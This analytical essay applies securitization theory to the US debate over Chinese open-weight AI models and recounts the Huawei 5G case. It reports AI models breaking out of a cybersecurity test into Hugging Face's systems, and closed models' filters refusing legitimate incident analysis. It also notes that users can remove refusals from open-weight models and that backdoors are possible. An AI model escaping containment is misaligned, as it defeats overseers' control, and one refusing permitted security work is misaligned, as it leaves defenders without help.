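# How national origin shapes whether open-weight AI models are treated as a security threat

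## Open-weight models and the dispute over foreign ones

Since January 2025, American officials, legislators and companies have argued over whether the United States should restrict open-weight AI models made by Chinese companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, alter it and build products on it, often for much less than American companies charge for access to their models. Some members of Congress and the Trump administration consider the Chinese models a danger to national security, while many technology companies think a ban would threaten competition. Scholars of international relations study such disputes as cases of securitization, the process by which an audience comes to accept, whether or not the danger is real, that an issue is a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

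### What a developer publishes

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine what the model produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an "open-weight" model as one whose weights anyone may download. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. An ordinary external hard drive can hold that, but running the model takes far more expensive hardware.

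A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). The opposite extreme is full open source, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines as publishing the code and the training data along with the weights. Hardly any developers publish all three. None of the Chinese models at the centre of the dispute comes with its training data, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. A company that downloads one can therefore inspect its weights but not the data it was trained on.

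### Three ways to use a Chinese model

An American who "uses DeepSeek" may be doing any of three things, and they differ in where the person's words end up.

What users type into DeepSeek's own app or website goes to China. Under DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects, processes and stores personal data there, uses it to train its models, and may give it to public authorities if it believes in good faith that it has to. The December 2024 policy left out the place of storage, and DeepSeek added it for European users the following February, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The early alarm was about data sent through the app and website. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the United States had barred from operating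 in the country. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the service overnight or switch it off, and users of the app have no copy to fall back on.

(The name on the screen does not always settle the matter. Other companies build apps on DeepSeek's API, and DeepSeek's policy leaves it to them to tell their users what happens to the data.)

An American cloud company can instead download the weights and run them in its own data centres. Amazon did this with DeepSeek's R1 model, and AWS, its cloud division, told customers that it does not share their inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* repeats the promise for the whole hosting service. AWS is vouching for its own product, but its assurances are plausible because DeepSeek has no part in running the machines. The cloud company can also patch the model, put filters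 around it or drop it from the catalogue.

The Chinese developer may keep some legal control over how others use its model. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which Willison reproduces, a business that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Other models carry fewer conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional investigation, reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American provider's infrastructure, and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept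 a commercial agreement with one.

The remaining option is self-hosting, in which a company downloads the weights and runs them on servers it owns or rents. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that data flowing back to Beijing from such a setup "simply cannot happen". This is true of the weights themselves, which do not open network connections. But the software around them does, and a model that an operator allows to browse the web or run code can send data out, regardless of who trained it.

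In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company whose website is the main place for sharing models. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

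Nobody else can alter or withdraw a self-hosted model, but its users have to maintain it themselves. "You do not buy it; you adopt it," one specialist told TechTarget. Most people who use China's open-weight models run them locally, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, but many do not, and the two groups face different risks even though the brand names are the same.

### Derivatives, distillation and the missing recall

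People usually fine-tune a model after downloading it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that its weights shift towards some task, such as answering customers' complaints. They can publish the result, called a derivative, under a new name, and others can adapt it again. Developers have put more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. Some derivatives are well-known American products. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model.

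People disagree about whether a product built on an adapted Chinese model is still Chinese. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a joint investigation. The committees worry that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and passed into other products, keeping its original training and behaviour but with no label showing where it came from. Only testing can settle the separate question of how much of the original survives adaptation.

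Distillation transfers a model's behaviour without its weights, by training a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. Laboratories everywhere distil their own models to get smaller ones that run faster and cost less. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defends ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but treats large-scale, covert distillation as theft. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took the same line in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of the covert kind. It is less clear how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from distillation.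 Uren notes that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and has no obvious motive to flatter Moonshot, doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

All this makes a model's national origin harder to identify. Cursor's product contains Chinese weights, and if the agencies are right, Chinese weights reproduce behaviour that American companies paid to develop.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models also have "no undo button". A developer can delete its download page, but people who already have the weights can keep them and make more copies. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a fix for published weights reaches only those who choose to install it. It is also impossible to monitor all the copies from one place, because they typically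 pass through many hands and several jurisdictions, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes.

Because of this permanence, Beijing cannot take Kimi K3 back from an American who has it, and Washington cannot remove it from the internet. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that Washington's most straightforward option would therefore be to outlaw the use of such models.

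### Capability, provenance and dependence

Critics of Chinese open-weight models tend to raise several objections at once. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues in a single sentence that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage, plants its ideology and security flaws in foreign systems, and gives Chinese intelligence more to attack. The announcement of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) has a headline about American companies becoming "addicted", but its text is about the models' origin, data and training. These objections involve at least three separate worries, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

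**Capability** is what a model can do, whoever uses it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user of an open-weight model can train the refusals away or delete the code that enforces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a property of open-weight models regardless of origin. Public reports cited by the House committees say that in September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack did not depend on the banks using Chinese AI, so a rule against their using it would not have stopped the attacker, and might have denied their defenders a tool like the one Hugging Face used.

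Concerns about provenance are about what a model's maker may have put into it, from slanted answers on political subjects to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Self-hosting doesn't protect against these, since whatever training put into the weights is downloaded with them, and suspicion is hard to dispel when the training data is unpublished. Corso called a backdoor "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case, and added that a maker would have to poison the training data with triggers that current models struggle to retain reliably. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that outsiders cannot see the training data of closed models either, or tell whether those models contain a backdoor. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a customer has equal reason to trust every maker. The provenance argument for singling out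 Chinese models rests mostly on the committees' claim that their developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

**Dependence** is the risk that users come to rely on a model and its supplier then raises the price, changes the terms or stops supplying it. The committees cite Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. A supplier of open weights cannot switch off a copy that a company already has, but it can withhold the next version or attach a stricter licence to it. The committees point to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Models become outdated within months, so losing the next version matters, though it leaves a customer some time to move. Some users also fear relying on American suppliers. Pierre Baque,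 whose company sells AI design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States choose Chinese weights because they do not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with critical data.

The worries also call for different remedies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' twelve recommendations. One of them, an American open-weight programme, would reduce dependence. Another, an "AI bill of materials", in effect an ingredients list for software, would help buyers trace provenance. Neither would do much about criminals using a capable model.

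The charge of theft by distillation fits none of the three, because it concerns how a company made its model and would stand even if the model never harmed anyone who ran it. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) nonetheless presented it as the first step in a sequence in which Chinese laboratories steal capabilities and give them away as open weights, which are then built into products that millions of Americans use.

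### The dispute in dates

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model whose abilities, as Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls, surprised the world.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3, at first only on its own platform.
- 20 July 2026: K3 has revived efforts inside the Trump administration towards a de facto ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).
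- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes K3's weights, as Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported the next day.
- 20 November 2026: the two House committees publish the findings of their investigation.

On 20 July, when talk of a ban reached the press, Kimi K3 was a service that Moonshot, a Beijing company, ran and could alter or shut down at will. Moonshot released the weights a week later, so an American company could also keep the model as a file on a server that Moonshot has no means of reaching. Officials and journalists called both the service and the file "Chinese", but it is unclear what that word adds to a security claim about a downloadable file.

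## Securitization theory and how to test it

Calling an open-weight model "Chinese" may simply mean that its developer has its headquarters in China. An official who adds that the model endangers the nation is usually asking for something, such as a ban, a new power or an exception to the normal rules. Securitization theory is an account of how people make such requests and why others grant or refuse them. Scholars in Copenhagen developed it around the end of the Cold War, and others have since revised nearly every part of it.

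### Security as a speech act

Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), asked what makes something a security problem. Most security writers at the time assumed that threats exist whether or not anyone talks about them, and that more security is better than less. Reformers who wanted governments to take poverty or pollution seriously shared both assumptions and only wanted to add to the list of threats. Wæver doubted that adding to the list was always an improvement, because the word "security" has long been associated with war and defence, and calling something a security problem invites the state to take charge of it.

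Wæver borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. In the same way, Wæver argued, a state representative who calls a development a security matter thereby claims a right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. He therefore wrote, in the chapter's most quoted line, that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He thought people in power could easily use the label for their own ends, and saw no sure way to prevent it.

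Eastern Europe was the main example. Its communist governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state, so people who wanted change had to keep their demands small enough to avoid that response. Western supporters of détente tried to persuade these governments to handle more matters as ordinary politics, which Wæver called desecuritization. In 1989 the regimes collapsed from the centre, when nobody in the ruling elite wanted to call the country to order. A claim that something threatens security can therefore fail, and a speaker who makes one risks some authority.

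### From a claim to a measure

In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They sorted issues by how societies treat them, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. Governments ignore non-political issues and handle political ones through budgets, laws and public argument. An issue becomes securitized when people accept it as a threat to survival that justifies going outside those procedures.

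*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, illustrates the sequence with the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron (the securitizing actor) declared France to be "at war" (the securitizing move). The referent object, the thing that needed protection, was the French people and the cohesion of the nation. The audience was the public, and the extraordinary measures that followed in many countries included curfews and lockdowns. Sweden faced the same virus, but its leaders avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

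The virus killed millions of people, so calling an issue securitized does not mean that the danger is imaginary.

A claim is only a move until an audience accepts it. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (Floyd, 2020) quotes the 1998 book's proviso that acceptance need not come from free and equal discussion. Coercion usually plays some part, but nobody can impose a securitization by force alone, so the speaker always has to argue the case to some extent. The book also required the actors to break free of rules that would otherwise bind them. If a senator tells a hearing that a Chinese model is a mortal danger and nothing happens afterwards, the senator has only made a move.

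In securitization theory, facilitating conditions are the circumstances that help a securitizing move succeed. Some concern the wording, which has to follow the expected pattern of a threat, a point of no return and a way out. Others concern the speaker's position and what people already associate with the thing feared. A file of model weights looks much less like a threat than a column of tanks, and it has no history of its own. The House committees' comparison of Chinese models with Huawei, whatever its merits, links the weights to Huawei's history.

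Researchers have used this scheme mostly to study migration, religion, climate change and disease. More recently Friis and Lysne have applied it to Huawei, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have coded texts about Chinese open-weight models.

### Words, listeners and routines

Wæver's version focuses mostly on the speaker. Thierry Balzacq objected in 2005 that the same words succeed in one place and fail in another, so the explanation must lie largely with the listeners and their circumstances. On this view, securitization is closer to persuasion than to a ceremony. The speaker has to connect with what the audience already feels and needs, the moment has to seem critical enough, and the audience has power of its own.

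Van der Westhuizen (2024), in *Huawei or the US way?*, used Balzacq's framework to explain why American officials failed to convince political and business leaders in Brazil and South Africa between 2019 and 2022 that Huawei's 5G equipment was a security threat. Most of America's allies restricted Huawei in some way after hearing much the same message, but these two governments did not. China was an important trading partner to both, Huawei was already established in their networks, and during the pandemic the supply of vaccines seemed a more immediate worry. Two countries are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and van der Westhuizen does not claim a precise causal link. Still, it is hard to explain the different responses with a theory that considers only how the message was worded.

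Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, often grouped as the Paris School, look less at speeches than at the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews this research. Bigo found that these professionals brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, and that other ways of seeing them, for example as questions of inequality, then disappeared. Huysmans noted that databases and computer networks often come before the political argument and shape it. Basaran studied the airport waiting zones where states hold people, and found that governments had often created such seemingly exceptional places through quite ordinary laws.

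For Chinese models, the equivalent would be a procurement officer who adds "country of developer" to a supplier questionnaire, or a network administrator who blocks a model's download page. A year later, nobody in that agency can use the model, even though nobody gave a speech and no legislature voted. This fits the 1998 definition poorly, because a lawful, routine measure can still treat something as a danger.

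Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, traces much of the disagreement to a split between philosophical and sociological readings of the theory. The split goes back to Austin, who distinguished what people do *in* saying something from what they bring about *by* saying it. For example, a government changes its legal position by declaring war, whether or not its citizens feel warlike. But a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy holds back, which no wording can guarantee.

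Philosophical readers of securitization theory ask how a securitizing move changes people's rights and duties, while sociological readers ask whether the move frightened or persuaded anyone, and why. Vuori defends the philosophical reading, partly because it is hard to hold any speaker responsible for securitization if circumstances produce it. Vuori accepts that circumstances help determine what act a speaker has performed, but wants researchers to study the act and its psychological effects separately, with different methods.

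That advice is useful even to someone who doesn't care about the philosophy. Statutes, orders and court rulings show who gained a power over Chinese models, while polls and company behaviour show who was persuaded. Either can easily happen without the other. An agency can gain the authority to ban a model that most voters have never heard of, and companies can drop a model out of nervousness when no rule requires it.

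### A threat from China or a threat from a model

*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to threats on a larger scale. Buzan and Wæver's earlier work had concentrated on states and similar groups, which can easily portray each other as threats. Persuading an audience that something endangers the whole world is harder. The paper introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization on this larger scale, in which people rank lesser threats by how they relate to one overarching threat. The Cold War is the usual example, since for decades governments on both sides judged distant civil wars, trade deals and even sporting contests by their bearing on it. In a niche securitization, by contrast, people treat a single thing, such as one technology, as a threat of limited importance.

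American officials may see China itself as the overarching threat, or they may see Chinese AI models as a niche threat. If the threat is China, officials can label a model dangerous because it is Chinese, as they might any other Chinese product, and proof that a self-hosted copy sends no data to China will change few minds. If the threat is the models, the officials' argument depends on what the models do, and the same proof should make a difference. How officials respond to favorable findings about a model is therefore some evidence of which view they hold.

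### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Not every warning is a securitizing move. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* separates arguments from threat from arguments from risk. As Narottam Gaan restates the distinction, an argument from threat is about direct causes of harm, whereas an argument from risk is about the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to long-term precautions. Corry was responding to a popular suggestion that risk had become the new security, so that governments now took exceptional measures permanently and against merely possible dangers. Corry objected that this suggestion conflated the two kinds of argument. Many statements about Chinese models make neither argument and belong to ordinary politics.

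Three tests help to tell them apart.

| | Threat-based | Risk-based | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the speaker describe the danger? | An enemy is causing harm or is about to | Certain conditions could lead to harm | A cost or fault, to weigh against benefits |
| What action does the speaker demand? | Stop it now, by exceptional means | Lasting precautions, such as testing and limits on use | Usual remedies, such as contracts, standards and lawsuits |
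| What does this justify? | Setting a rule aside, such as the need to prove harm | Continuing oversight wherever the conditions exist | Nothing beyond the government's normal powers |

Suppose that a Chinese company publishes the weights of a coding model called Heron. A university laboratory then finds that 4 in every 100 programs Heron writes contain a flaw that would let an attacker steal passwords. Nobody knows why. (Both the model and the finding are invented.)

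In a threat-based speech, a member of Congress says that Beijing is planting vulnerabilities in American software and that the Commerce Department must ban Heron this week instead of waiting until a password is stolen.

A colleague who prefers a risk-based argument says any model may write insecure code without its users noticing, and that this is harder to rule out when the training data is secret and the developer has to obey an unfriendly government. Hospitals and power companies should therefore test the code that models write for them and record which models they use.

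Someone arguing within ordinary politics calls Heron a sloppy product. They say that agencies should mark it down when comparing bids, and that customers who lose money should be able to sue the seller.

All three speeches use the same number from the laboratory. The member who wants a ban has added an intention that the laboratory did not find, and has asked to skip proof of harm. The member could still be right, since Beijing might have done it deliberately and intelligence agencies might know things that a university does not. But the figure of 4 in 100 does not support these additional claims.

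The colleague's argument is still risk-based even though it includes the developer's government, because origin is one of several conditions that can be weighed against each other. Risk-based arguments are not always gentler than threat-based ones, since a threat can pass, but precautions against a standing risk have no obvious end date.

Actual statements are often mixed. In a single letter, a politician may describe an enemy in alarming terms and then ask a company to answer some questions by the end of the month. Recording the three answers separately is better than giving such a letter a single label. If a single label is unavoidable, the demand and what it would justify should count for more than the tone, since politicians risk very little by using alarming words.

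### Objections

Critics have objected most to how the theory treats the audience. The 1998 book required only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and did not explain how to detect this. Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". Mark Salter proposed distinguishing popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations, but this does not settle which of them counts.

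Paul Roe's study of the Iraq war offers a more practical answer by separating moral support from formal permission. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. *‘Securitization’ revisited* accordingly advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act.

Floyd thinks the discussion has stretched the word "audience" too far. In everyday English, an audience is the people a speaker addresses. In a securitizing move, the speaker warns those causing the threat and promises protection to those under it, and the government can act without either group's agreement. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, for example, people in the affected parts of West Africa strongly opposed the emergency response intended to protect them. Floyd prefers to call people who approve or object on others'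 behalf, including scholars, "functional actors". This is a fair point about the word, but it matters less in Washington, where Congress and the courts have a formal say and their decisions are public.

Measuring success is a more serious problem. Jackson suggested policy change as an indicator in an article on trafficking in Central Asia, but policies change by degrees and for many reasons. Vuori rejects changed behaviour as a criterion because even a failed move alters the situation for the next speaker. A speaker can also establish that something is a security issue and then get terrible results from the policy. Karyotis and colleagues have suggested replacing the yes-or-no answer with a scale that runs from overwhelming failure through precarious, conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success. The scale fits real politics better, though two researchers could still rate the same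 case differently.

According to Baele and Thomson, studies of securitization seldom explain how they selected the speeches they analyse. *‘Securitization’ revisited* adds that the field has concentrated on securitizing moves that succeeded. A researcher who reads only the speeches that preceded a ban will naturally conclude that speeches lead to bans. Researchers can reduce this bias by setting the rule for choosing texts beforehand and counting the bills that failed.

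Some critics object that the theory gives no way to tell whether a threat is real, and suspect that people who use it don't take national security seriously. Its defenders can reply that they study how something comes to be treated as a threat, which doesn't require deciding whether it is one, just as someone can study why juries convict without deciding whether each defendant was guilty. I think that reply is correct but incomplete.

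Readers can know that officials have securitized an issue without knowing whether to support the resulting measures. The Copenhagen School generally preferred desecuritization in the long run, because emergency politics shuts down debate. Others argue that some dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment. Floyd has tried to settle such cases with a "just securitization theory", a set of criteria that together would make a securitization morally right.

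Any such criteria need evidence from outside the theory. Some of that evidence is unusually easy to get for an open-weight model, because outsiders can test the model themselves. Its makers' intentions are much harder to establish.

### Five questions for judging a case

1. Who speaks? A cabinet secretary can issue an order, while a committee chairman can hold hearings and write letters. A company can only ask. Floyd describes arms manufacturers as requesting securitization from governments, sometimes to sell their products and sometimes because they see a real threat. American AI companies that warn about Chinese competitors are in a similar position. Their interest is a reason to check the claim, but it does not refute it.

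2. What is to be protected? It might be users' personal data, the software in hospitals or the American lead in AI. The answer should be specific enough for someone to work out whether self-hosting would protect it. Speakers often slide from one referent object to another.

3. Who must accept? For a statute it is Congress and the president, and perhaps later a court. Downloadable weights add everyone who already has a copy. Inspectors can find a banned antenna on a roof, but a company could go on running a renamed derivative without anyone noticing, so a ban on models would depend more than a ban on equipment does on the people it binds.

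4. Which rule is broken? The analyst should be able to name it, for instance the expectation that a government shows harm before it bans a named company's product. Pointing out that a measure is lawful does not settle the matter, since legislatures can write exceptions into law. If nobody can name a broken rule, the case is probably ordinary politics, or the sort of routine that interests the Paris School.

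5. Would the claim stand if the developer were American? This is a thought experiment: keep the weights, the licence and the test results, and move only the headquarters. A warning that criminals can strip out a model's safeguards survives the move. A warning that Beijing can put pressure on the developer does not.

A claim that fails the fifth question may still be true. Chinese companies work under Chinese law, and American officials have long worried about article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which they read as obliging people and companies to help the intelligence services. To answer the question, the speaker has to say which fact about China matters, and that fact can then be checked against how people use the model. A law can force a developer to hand over data it holds, but not data it never received. It could perhaps force the developer to tamper with the next version.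 But if a claim would apply equally to an American model and officials act on it only against Chinese ones, something other than the stated reason is affecting the decision.

### Rival explanations

If officials call a model a threat and a ban follows, their speeches may have done little to cause it. Perhaps the model was dangerous and the government would have banned it anyway. The government may have wanted to protect American companies from a cheaper competitor, or relations with China may have become so bad that almost any Chinese product would have been banned. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, gave both of the last two explanations during the Huawei dispute. Van der Westhuizen recounts him saying that the Americans were "jealous" of a company that had outstripped them, and were using it as a pawn in their fight with China.

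If officials are responding to real danger, we would expect them to act after someone discovers a fault, and to treat an American model with the same fault in much the same way. If their concern is data going to China, they would restrict the app and leave self-hosted copies alone. This is harder to test because a government may have evidence that it cannot publish. But it can usually show such evidence to a court or to allies, and their reactions help show whether the danger is real.

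If the motive were instead commercial protection, calls for a ban would follow price cuts and lost customers more closely than security findings, and would come mainly from companies that sell closed models. American cloud companies that make money by hosting Chinese models would tend to oppose a ban. Restrictions would be tightest where an American product could readily take over the market. Lobbying records can help test this explanation, although a company that lobbies for its own profit may also be right about the danger.

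The general rivalry explanation predicts that the details of the model hardly matter. Officials would use the same phrases about models as about other Chinese goods, would treat an app and a self-hosted file much the same, and might offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for unrelated concessions in trade talks. This explanation overlaps with macrosecuritization, but rivalry can drive policy without anyone having to persuade an audience that survival is at stake.

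These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them rules out securitization, which concerns how a measure wins acceptance more than why someone first wanted it. The best evidence that the security argument mattered would be a proposal that failed when its sponsors presented it as ordinary trade or consumer policy but passed when they presented it as a matter of national survival, while the model, the market and relations with China stayed roughly the same. Such comparisons are rare. Survey experiments can come closer by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts about a model in different words, but the respondents are rarely the people who must approve a ban.

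## Case history: Huawei and 5G networks

The history of Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment runs mobile networks in many countries, comes fairly close to such a comparison. American politicians made much the same claim about the company in 2012 and 2018. Little happened at first, but a ban followed the second time. American officials then took the claim to Europe, where most governments accepted only part of it.

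### From a warning to a ban

By 2010 the FBI, politicians and outside experts were warning that Chinese telecommunications companies could endanger the United States. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei and a Chinese competitor, ZTE, and urged the country to "view with suspicion" their advance into the American market. In a statement printed by Converge Digest, ZTE replied that the committee had examined where vendors were located rather than how secure their equipment was. It added that the committee had ignored Western vendors, whose Chinese manufacturing partners made most of the equipment then in use in the United States. ZTE was defending its sales, but its complaint was reasonable.

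In *Huawei, 5G and Security*, the Norwegian researchers Friis and Lysne (2021) attribute the weak response to the political mood. Since the 1990s, Western governments had traded with China and brought it into bodies such as the World Trade Organization, hoping it would gradually become more democratic. The Trump administration abandoned that policy and accused China of exploiting American openness to steal technology and subsidise its own industry. Critics of Huawei could now also cite China's 2017 intelligence law.

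Three measures followed in quick succession:

- In 2018 Congress barred the armed forces from using Huawei and ZTE equipment.
- In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. This cut the company off from American chips.
- In April 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced a "5G Clean Path" to keep the communications of American embassies off Chinese networks. It grew into the Clean Network, a campaign that also covered apps, app stores, cloud services and cables.

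By 2020, the campaign was about China at least as much as about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. It covered apps, cables and mobile phone masts, which have little in common except the nationality of the companies behind them. American prosecutors had meanwhile charged Huawei with racketeering and stealing trade secrets, and its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, with fraud. Friis and Lysne point out that these charges had nothing to do with 5G security.

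Congress also decided to pay smaller carriers to remove equipment they had already installed. It provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, and Congress did not authorise borrowing for the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers had certified by mid-June 2026 that the equipment was gone in 53 of 126 projects. Most of the projects had a deadline of 8 May. Over the years, carriers blamed delays on lack of money, late deliveries, labour shortages and the weather. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reported that the FCC repaid the loan in September with the proceeds of a spectrum auction.

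### Why inspection did not settle the matter

Friis and Lysne asked whether the alarm over Huawei was simply part of America's confrontation with China or whether something about 5G supported it. They also asked whether a ban was the right remedy and how Europe had responded. They treated the United States as the securitizing actor and Europe as its audience, and traced speeches, laws and policy documents on both sides. Since they could not know officials' motives, they examined the technology separately to judge how strong the officials' arguments were.

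They found that the security argument was easier to win for 5G than it had been for 4G. 5G's designers meant it to carry phone calls, broadcasting, emergency services and military communications on a single network, connect a practically unlimited number of devices, and respond within milliseconds, fast enough to control machines remotely. Spying on or sabotaging such a network could do far more harm than with 4G. Much of this was still a forecast in 2021.

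Huawei offered to let buyers inspect its equipment. Countries that distrust each other have long traded even weapons, because a buyer who can inspect the goods thoroughly does not have to trust the seller. Huawei had run an evaluation centre in Britain since 2010, and in 2018 it announced a laboratory in Germany where operators and regulators could read its source code. Friis and Lysne give four reasons why such inspection could not protect buyers.

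1. There is too much to read. By one estimate, a full analysis of the code of Microsoft Windows would take between 35 and 350 years of one person's work, without a single mistake. An operating system is only one layer of a product, and the chips beneath it can contain billions of components.
2. Virus scanners do not help, because they compare a suspect system with one that is known to be healthy. If the manufacturer put the malicious code there in the first place, no healthy version exists.
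3. Monitoring the equipment in use catches only some attacks. Large leaks of data are conspicuous, but researchers have proved that slow ones can be undetectable. Sabotage is easier to notice, though by then the damage is done.
4. Each software update starts the work again. Operators cannot refuse updates, which often close security holes, so they have to trust the vendor for as long as the equipment is in service.

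This is a strong argument, but it applies to any complicated network equipment, including equipment from Huawei's competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. It shows that buyers must trust their vendor, but not that Huawei deserves less trust than the others. To argue that Huawei does, officials had to look beyond the equipment to the company, and then to its government. R Street (2020), a Washington think tank, concluded that nobody can be truly neutral about a company's country of origin, but that excluding risky vendors is not enough to make a network secure.

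Friis and Lysne cite the British evaluation centre as evidence. Huawei owned the centre and staffed it with people who held British security clearances, and a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw it. In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei. Friis and Lysne take this to mean that full inspection is not feasible.

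The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* gives narrower reasons. Huawei could not reliably turn the same source code into the same finished program, so the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. The Strategist's *Huawei* pointed out that much of the centre's testing might therefore have been irrelevant to the equipment in use. Huawei also had too little control over third-party software, some of which would lose support in 2020, years before the products containing it were due to be retired. The board blamed Huawei's engineering. The NCSC had become less confident about the long term, but it still considered the centre the best way to manage the risk.

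The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) recorded no material progress. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted a more favourable finding, that the NCSC did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei had an obvious reason to quote it, but the finding matters because British officials had unusually close access to the company's code and reported poor workmanship, which is also dangerous because any attacker can exploit it. By 2021 Huawei had made considerable progress in matching its source code to its finished programs, although the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) saw no overall improvement in quality. The specific problem from 2018 was at least partly fixable, but the four reasons against relying on inspection remained.

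Friis and Lysne claim that securitization would have failed if a simple technical solution had met every concern the Americans raised. The Huawei case cannot test this claim because no such solution existed. The claim also depends on the concerns having been technical rather than about China itself.

### How European governments kept Huawei out

American officials pressed their allies hard not to use Huawei. Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned in 2020 that countries choosing the company could jeopardise intelligence sharing with the United States. European governments mostly agreed that 5G needed protection, but they were reluctant to treat China as an enemy. In 2019 the European Commission described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival", depending on the subject.

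In May 2019 officials from 32 countries, including the United States, met in Prague and agreed on 20 principles for secure 5G networks. Without naming China or Huawei, the resulting Prague Proposals advise governments to consider whether another country could influence a supplier, taking into account that country's "model of governance" and whether it has agreements on security or data protection. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020, a set of voluntary measures, also leaves out names. It lets governments restrict or exclude suppliers they consider risky, which officials came to call "high-risk vendors".

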